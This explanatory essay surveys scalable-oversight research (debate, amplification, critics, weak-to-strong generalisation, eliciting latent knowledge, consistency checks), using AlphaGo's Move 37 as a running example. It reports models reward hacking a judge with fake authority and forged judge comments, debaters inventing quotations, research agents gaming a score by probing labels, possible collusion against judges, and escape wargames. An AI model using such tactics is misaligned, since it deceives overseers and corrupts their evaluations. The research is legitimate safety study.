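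Yudkowsky's second example was a Go network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. A developer could train another network to reach the first one's conclusions immediately, then let that one run for longer. But without the results of games, the system cannot check whether it is still improving, and it will eventually settle on whatever conclusion the original network would have reached. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

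They also discussed how accurate the imitation has to be. Yudkowsky liked the idea that a perfect copy of a good person would be as good as that person. But he argued that producing one would take an AI more capable than the person, so developers would have to build a dangerous system before the safe one. A rougher copy might differ from the person in ways that no human could detect. Christiano agreed, and said he wasn't relying on perfect copies. He needed a stronger overseer with insight into the weaker system's reasoning, and a way to find situations in which the system would behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if someone proved either was impossible. A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* quoted his 2017 estimate that the basic strategy had a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%".

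### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making AI assistants compete, rather than cooperate as they do in amplification. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

Suppose the traveller asks where to go. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of the passport or the express service, but each debater had a reason to mention the fact that helped its side. The traveller also doesn't have to hear every argument about both places, because the debate follows a single line of objections and replies.

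A beginner at Go cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can answer the move, and the two can play on until the game is over. The beginner then only has to count the score. The value of the original move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, and one game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree.

That evidence is only as reliable as the players. Two copies of KataGo would both tend to evaluate a large ring of stones as safe, so a game between them might never include the attack that amateurs have learned to use against it. The beginner would then count the score correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the position. Go is also a contest between two sides, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems come in that form.

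For other questions, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a hypothesis to test with experiments. They also prove a theorem about how much a limited judge could learn from perfect debaters.

### What the theorem proves

Replace the human judge with a fast computer program $H$, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI gives an answer and $H$ checks it, the pair can handle the class of problems called NP, in which a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. With two debaters, Alice wins on question $q$ if

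$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1$$

In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until $H$ accepts her case. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in a class called PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which perfect play gives the correct answer. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe it is far larger than NP.

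Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a huge question. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion. Suppose Alice claims there is one more than that. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. At least one count is therefore wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

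The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that both debaters play perfectly. To point to the wrong half, Bob has to know how many primes it contains, which may take a vast amount of computation. The theorem also lets someone choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas human judges have their own abilities and biases. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

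"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment, which involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so every statement in these debates was reliable evidence, whereas a debater who writes in English can make things up.

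### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The researchers blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from later changing what they had meant by a statement, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. But no rule stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could find.

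Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that has factors no one in the debate can find. The honest debater runs a quick test showing that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof that the test works contains an error they can't locate. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart, but they could not find a reliable way to do so for the physics questions.

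If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge only has time to check 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding the error is 2%. Otherwise, the argument looks just like an honest one. Arguments can easily become this long when a person has to follow them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in the form an AI uses but far too long to write out in steps that a human can judge.

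*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gave an earlier protocol that greatly reduced the computation the honest debater needs. It did so by making the debaters write out the full argument in a form people can judge, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). The protocol in the 2025 paper avoids this by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one simple enough for a human to judge.

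Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice has hidden an error so well that she can't locate it herself, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't know which of them to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth without using much more computation than she does. A dishonest Alice then gains almost nothing on average.

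An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being correct. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the conclusion has a 37% chance. If each has a 98% chance, the conclusion has a 13% chance. The protocol rejects such an unstable argument even when every step is true. When a conclusion needs only most of its many independent pieces of evidence to hold up, its probability hardly changes if each piece becomes slightly less certain.

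The protocol therefore prevents some false approvals but causes false rejections. Barnes admired the proof but doubted that it solved the original physics examples. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might hide a flaw, and the hard part was accepting the sound ones. The theorem also had to be corrected. According to a version from July 2026, which fixes the error, an earlier preprint had defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong.

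### Human judges

The newest experiment with human judges found a moderate benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

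People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Debate therefore helped people correct themselves, while one-sided advice didn't. But guessing would have given 50%, so about half of the improvement from debate only brought people up to that level.

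When Carro and colleagues pooled judges' votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not raise it further. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

Earlier studies reported much higher accuracy, but on an easier kind of question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about short stories that only the debaters could read.

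| Study | Debaters | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Judge's own guess | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | Judge's first answer | 41% | 58% |

In the two story experiments, debaters could quote the text, which gave the judge genuine evidence they had lacked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many errors in the consultancies of Michael and colleagues to the lone adviser obscuring that evidence. The judges lacked information rather than skill, unlike the professionals who watched Move 37.

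In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with AI judges. Without any beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that could be due to chance.

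### Critics

A simpler assistant only looks for mistakes. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained models to criticise computer code. On naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's work, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The models also reported problems that did not exist, so someone still had to check their criticisms.

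Whether a critic helps depends on both the critic and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, adding the critic made no measurable difference. There, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. With only five pairs tested, it is still a hypothesis that these differences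 explain the results.

Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added nothing to a single criticism, so developers may get most of the benefit without running a longer debate. In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points but left the rate of false rejections about the same. A critic gives the judge reasons to doubt bad answers, but does much less to correct the judge's distrust of good ones.

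These experiments do not show what happens when a model is trained for a long time on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. A model playing Alice wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged them without seeing the correct answers. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In the debate versions, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the fraction $r$ of the votes that went to her, and Bob's was $1-r$.

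Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. She declared problems flawed, wrote with false authority, and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as the critic, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same, and Alice's stayed about the same after it peaked.

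| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when to stop. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions, the format that RLHF commonly uses with people, the judge was easier to fool.

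Bob also learned tricks. In early runs with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and errors, and letting Alice reply undid some of the damage. The researchers think fooling the judge is the default result of such training unless developers restrict the debaters.

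In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He improved only slowly, but when they trained him to judge the solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. A model can therefore recognise a correct answer and still struggle to convince a weaker judge.

### As the gap grows

All these methods should work less well as the system pulls further ahead of its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the decline by having AI models of different abilities play games in which one model, the guard, tried to catch or resist another. They gave each model one Elo rating as a guard, $E_G$, and one as an opponent, $E_H$. The guard's chance of winning is then

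$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. The researchers worked out how these ratings change with a model's general ability, as ranked on Chatbot Arena. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
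|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice harmful code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best by a wide margin, but its success rate is about half, which a judge could match by picking one of two answers at random. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters became hardly any better at misleading them. The test assumed that the debaters really opposed each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

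The estimates already allow for crossing the gap in several steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If one large step would succeed 50% of the time, four smaller steps that each succeed 90% of the time would raise the overall chance to 66%, but at 80% each they would lower it to 41%. Smaller steps help only if each is much safer than the large one. Even with the best choice of steps, success rates were no higher than those in the table, and they fell further for stronger systems.

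*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) doubts that a human judge can keep up once both the truth and a sophisticated lie are beyond the judge's reasoning. It proposes that the AI systems resolve their disagreement together, using methods from human mediation. This removes the incentive to win by any means, but it relies more on the systems' willingness to cooperate honestly.

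### What could an assistant have shown Michael Redmond?

On 10 March 2016, an AI assistant could have used Redmond's demonstration board to show Lee's most natural replies to Move 37, and how the stone on the fifth line would later help AlphaGo at the top. It could also have shown what would have happened after a more ordinary move. An expert who followed these variations might well have stopped thinking that Move 37 was a mistake.

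A critic could easily have replied that the move gives Lee three points of territory per stone along the edge. That is true, and every professional in the room had learned to care about it. Irving and colleagues worried about judges like these, who evaluate each argument by whether it agrees with what they already believe. If the debate stopped after twenty moves, the territory would be visible on the board, but much of the influence would not. Irving and colleagues would want an honest debater to admit that the question was still open, and judges to reward the admission when the debater could justify it.

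An assistant could play the game to the end, but one result is weak evidence about one move, especially when other moves were about as good. To detect a difference of one percentage point in win rate between two moves, it would have to play about 20,000 games after each. A program could do that, and Redmond could read the totals. But he would then be accepting the move because of its results, as happened in AlphaGo's training, without using his own judgement of Go.

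Amplification would get further without the final score, though it would still be limited by the judgment of the people it relies on. A team of experts could divide the question into hundreds of variations and assess the position at the end of each. But if they all undervalued influence in the centre, they would do so in every variation, and combining their answers would not correct the mistake.

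AlphaGo's search also had to stop somewhere and assess the position it had reached, relying partly on a value network that had learned what kinds of position tend to win. If Redmond had asked why the position at the end of a variation was good for Black, the assistant could have extended the variation, and he could have asked the same question about the new position. At some point the assistant could honestly have answered only that positions like this one usually win.

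Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from reasoning step by step, which debate is designed to check, from knowledge that comes from learning patterns in data. They note that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they could not write out an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. An AI that had to turn a pattern into explicit steps might produce an argument so long that neither debater could find a flaw in it, and the judge could not tell it from a dishonest one.

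The assistant could offer its track record instead. If AlphaGo's value network had given Black a 60% chance of winning in 10,000 earlier positions, and Black had won about 6,000 of those games, Redmond would have a reason to trust its estimate without understanding it. That record would be good evidence for ordinary positions and weaker evidence for strange ones, like the one AlphaGo misjudged in game four. A track record also requires past cases in which someone eventually learned the right answer, and an AI that recommends a ten-year policy may have none.

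Christiano has illustrated the resulting choice with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up everything the AI could do that they don't understand. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to check. They concluded that for those decisions, people would need grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its training data without verifying each answer.

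## Can an AI learn from sound human judgements and apply them where humans fail?

Sometimes it can. In experiments, a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels often becomes more accurate than the supervisor, especially if it has already learned a lot about the task. But researchers measured that accuracy against known correct answers. Where people can't judge the work, nobody has those answers, and there is still no reliable way to predict what a system will do.

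One approach is to train only on cases that people judge well, in the hope that the system will extend the right standard to the rest. In Go, experts would score simple captures, nearly finished games and other positions they understand. The trained system would then judge moves like Move 37 without their help. Debate and amplification are meant to improve the human judge, whereas this approach leaves out cases the judge is likely to get wrong.

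### Two rules that fit the same judgements

The experts' scores for easy positions fit at least two rules. One gives high scores to moves that help to win, and the other gives high scores to moves that an expert would call good. The rules differ only where the experts are wrong, so if developers leave out every position that experts misjudge, the training data will fit both rules equally well.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Like the system Christiano described in 2018, the AI relies on a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the network must take the tampering into account to predict the false picture, although a person watching the recording would see nothing wrong. More cameras might help, but the researchers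 wanted a method that would work even if a plan defeated every camera. They proposed adding a reporter to the network and training it to use the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

In Go, the problem arises without any tampering. Suppose a program evaluates positions far better than any expert, and its developers train a reporter to classify moves as good or bad. They train it on positions where experts are sure of the answer, perhaps from games between beginners. Training could produce either a direct translator, which reports the program's own evaluation, or a human simulator, which predicts what an expert would say on seeing the board.

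| Move | In the training data? | Expert's verdict | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple capture | Yes | Good | Good | Good |
| Obvious waste of a turn | Yes | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Strange but strong | No | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Attractive blunder | No | Good | Bad | Good |

Both reporters match every training label, so they score equally in training. But if the experts make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. Suppose they label 10,000 positions and get 100 wrong. The simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 9,900. So carefully selecting the training positions can, at best, make the two reporters' scores equal.

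Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not tell us if it is. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that a system will say yes if it gives whichever answer its questioner is most likely to believe.

Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator. The program already has to understand the situation to make its predictions, so translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But if the program's concepts differ greatly from human ones, translating them could be harder than simulating a person.

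Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later offered prizes for ways to favour the translator. A human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or a convincing fake, so one group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator could use the network's internal activity as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary more without being more accurate.

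These arguments show that training on easy cases could produce a human simulator, but it takes experiments to find out how often it would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately rejected any strategy for which they could find one plausible failure.

### A weak model in place of the human

If no human can judge a task, researchers cannot check whether a system has learned to do it properly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI got around this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by putting a small AI model in the human's place and using tasks with known answers.

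They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what the student might achieve. When the student does better than its supervisor, the researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

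$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The supervisor gets 700 right, the student 780, and the copy trained on correct answers 900. The student has recovered (780 − 700)/(900 − 700), or 40% of the gap. If it had copied all the supervisor's answers, it would have recovered none of the gap. Even a student that recovered the whole gap would get 100 questions wrong.

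The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest. The results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Student's job | Share recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Choose between two answers, for instance about ethics or common sense | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
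| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps |
| Reward modelling | Predict which ChatGPT reply people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, although they had been trained only to copy their supervisors' labels. To improve results on the language tests, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, results improved when they trained a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. Neither method worked everywhere. In a follow-up, EleutherAI, a research group, tested several variations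 and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a version of the confidence term.

Burns and colleagues did not establish why reward modelling gave the weakest results, but they found two clues. First, the student improved when they began by training it to produce the conversations in the data, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap, which suggests that the student had made little use of the relevant qualities before. Second, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once, a sign that it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Combining the extra training with stopping when accuracy peaked recovered 30–40% of the gap, about as much as on the other tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

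Reward modelling is also the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" answers in this test were the preferences of human raters, so a student that recovered the whole gap would be very good at predicting what people prefer. That would not show whether it could recognise a good reply that people reject.

### Copying mistakes and correcting them

The student's overall accuracy does not show how many of the supervisor's mistakes it copied. In the invented test, suppose the student agrees with the supervisor on 660 of the 700 questions the supervisor got right and on 180 of the 300 the supervisor got wrong. The student has corrected 120 mistakes and made 40 new ones. It agrees with the supervisor on 84% of the questions, but the supervisor is right on only 70%, so the student must have copied some mistakes. Burns and colleagues found this pattern in all three kinds of task. The confidence term helped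 mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes.

A student can correct its supervisor's mistakes because it has learned a great deal before it sees any labels. If the errors have no pattern the student can easily learn, the rule behind the correct labels is easier to learn than the errors. Given unlimited labels, a student trained only to match them should eventually reproduce the errors too, and so do no better than its supervisor. In the experiments, which used limited data, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. In early tests with artificial errors, the student also did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

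The experts' shared rule against fifth-line shoulder hits would be very easy to imitate, so a student that had learned to correct a small model's scattered errors might still learn this mistaken rule.

The student and supervisor may also know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on the labels of a supervisor with only 70%. On this account, the student can learn from the supervisor's correct labels while keeping much of what it already knew.

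*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the mistakes that hold the student back are those about patterns the student represents well but the supervisor does not. In Go, a program might represent a kind of central influence that its human supervisors cannot see. Training on their labels would then lead it to give that influence no weight, even though it could have used the pattern to judge moves better than they do.

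### Why a small model is not a person

Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which their set-up is probably too easy. First, language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting a small model's errors. Human judgements could therefore be easier to learn to imitate than a small model's, and the experiment may understate the risk that a student will copy its supervisor.

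The second concerns where the student's knowledge came from. Many of the tests resemble questions that people discuss online, so the large model had probably been trained on good answers to similar ones. Training on the labels only had to bring that knowledge out. But before March 2016, no human writing explained why AlphaGo should play Move 37. A system that found such an idea through its own experience would have no human example of the right verdict on it.

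Burns and colleagues tested this second concern with images. They used AlexNet, an old and fairly weak network, to label pictures for models that had learned from images without seeing any labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet, so the effect does not depend entirely on having already seen correct answers. To address the first concern, the researchers suggested having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, since the mistakes would at least be human and adults could check the results.

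### Improving the score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed training methods, tested them and shared their findings. The task was to predict which chat reply people preferred, with small open models as supervisor and student. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and about $18,000 in computing costs, the AI agents recovered 97%.

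Their best method also worked on other data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences partly explains this. They also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

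The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a more direct trick in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. They disqualified the entries and recommended testing such methods on completely new data.

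New data would not help if nobody could label it correctly. Researchers can calculate the share recovered only if they know how often the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this a central objection to relying on generalisation. If people cannot evaluate the real task, they cannot directly measure whether good performance on an easier one has carried over to it. Developers would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way to judge the real task, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and Bowkis and colleagues consider both unsolved.

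### From easy problems to hard ones

Weak-to-strong experiments use flawed labels for all kinds of questions. Easy-to-hard generalisation is closer to the original hope, because developers train the system on correct answers to easy problems and test it on hard ones.

The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, including a 2024 study which found that training on easy problems worked almost as well for hard ones as training on hard problems did. Another study found that this kind of transfer was more dependable for reward models than for the models that produce the answers, which is encouraging for efforts to build better judges.

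Kordi and colleagues' own results were less favourable. They ranked the questions in six standard tests by difficulty, which they estimated from the answers of thousands of language models. They used the same curve that had turned people's choices between clips into rewards, but replaced the two clips' totals with a model's ability and a question's difficulty. They then divided each test into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, it sometimes left models less accurate than without it. The pattern held for seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, although the amount of transfer varied from test to test.

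The training sets in that study were small (a tenth of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, is only about 130 questions), and the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the given answers. Other kinds of training may carry over better. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training only on easy problems improved results on hard ones with nearly every method tested, except plain supervised fine-tuning. For example, training on three-step plans improved results on five-step plans. But almost nothing transferred when the same procedure appeared in a different form, such as code instead of ordinary language.

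Including reasoning in the training examples can also help a model generalize. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models trained only on the answers to Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, learned shortcuts that failed on larger grids and puzzles with more boxes. Models whose examples included the reasoning consistently did better on these harder versions. A Go expert who explained each judgement might likewise teach a model more than one who gave only scores, though the explanations would also pass on the expert's misconceptions.

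It is also unclear how well these tests represent problems that people cannot judge. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between what is hard for models and what is hard for people. A question that no human can check might therefore be easy for a model, and the transfer might then work better than their results suggest. But a planning puzzle has the same standard of success at every size, and people make no systematic mistakes about what counts as a solution. Better results on larger puzzles therefore show that a model has extended a skill, but not whether it would give the correct answer when people believe a wrong one.

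### When something stands out more than the truth

Some researchers try to avoid human judgement altogether by looking for answers that are coherent according to the model itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. The method then trains the model on those labels. On standard tests, this worked about as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from crowd workers.

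A coherent set of labels can still be wrong. A follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, cautions that simple methods of this kind may fail where human beliefs are consistent and prominent but mistaken. The Go players' rule about the fifth line is an example of such a belief.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when another feature of the data stands out more than truth. The researchers tested unsupervised methods and an easy-to-hard method, which learned from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and then had to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. In one test, they gave each problem a right and a wrong solution and said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The character's opinion carried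 no information about which solution was right, but it made the methods less accurate.

The researchers also used politicians' statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the instructions were to judge accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by politics. Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions. A good method should have been unsure about the opinions, but many were as confident about them as about the mathematics, and one marked every typically liberal answer as correct.

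No method performed reliably across the tests, and combining easy-to-hard training with unsupervised methods helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, and some of their data mixtures were artificial. They could see each failure only because they had the correct labels. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they warned that in real use, where no such labels exist, a method might keep failing unnoticed until it caused a disaster.

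### Finding errors without knowing the answer

People can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of reaching the final, at least one forecast must be wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general test. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and check whether the system's answers are related in that way too.

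Chess has several such relations. Turning the board around does not change who should win if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. When a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation either. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open program that plays far better than any human. It evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

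| Change that should make no difference | Positions tested | Evaluation shifted by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

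Large contradictions were rare, but in the worst examples shown, rotating or reflecting the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela estimated Black's chance at zero, because the move let White force checkmate. An amateur could recognise such a contradiction without being able to evaluate either position.

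Searching more positions per move made Leela more consistent, but failures fell by a smaller factor than search grew. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling, so a low failure rate on ordinary positions can be misleading.

A system can pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose two positions have the same true value $y$, and the program's evaluations of them are off by $e_1$ and $e_2$. The difference between its evaluations is

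$$(y+e_1)-(y+e_2) = e_1-e_2$$

Nobody needs to know the true value, because it cancels out. If the evaluations are 0.8 and 0.2, at least one of them must be off by 0.3 or more. But any error that the two share also cancels out, so if the program overrated both positions by 0.3, the check would not detect it.

Making a system pass one check may not help much with others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, the share of question pairs with seriously contradictory forecasts fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of questions whose answers changed substantially with the wording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If developers trained a system on a fixed set of checks, good results on those checks would be weak evidence about its other judgements.

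Consistency checks are also poor at telling the two reporters apart. A human simulator that marked down every fifth-line shoulder hit would do so however the board was rotated and whichever colour was to move, so it would pass both checks and still reject Move 37.
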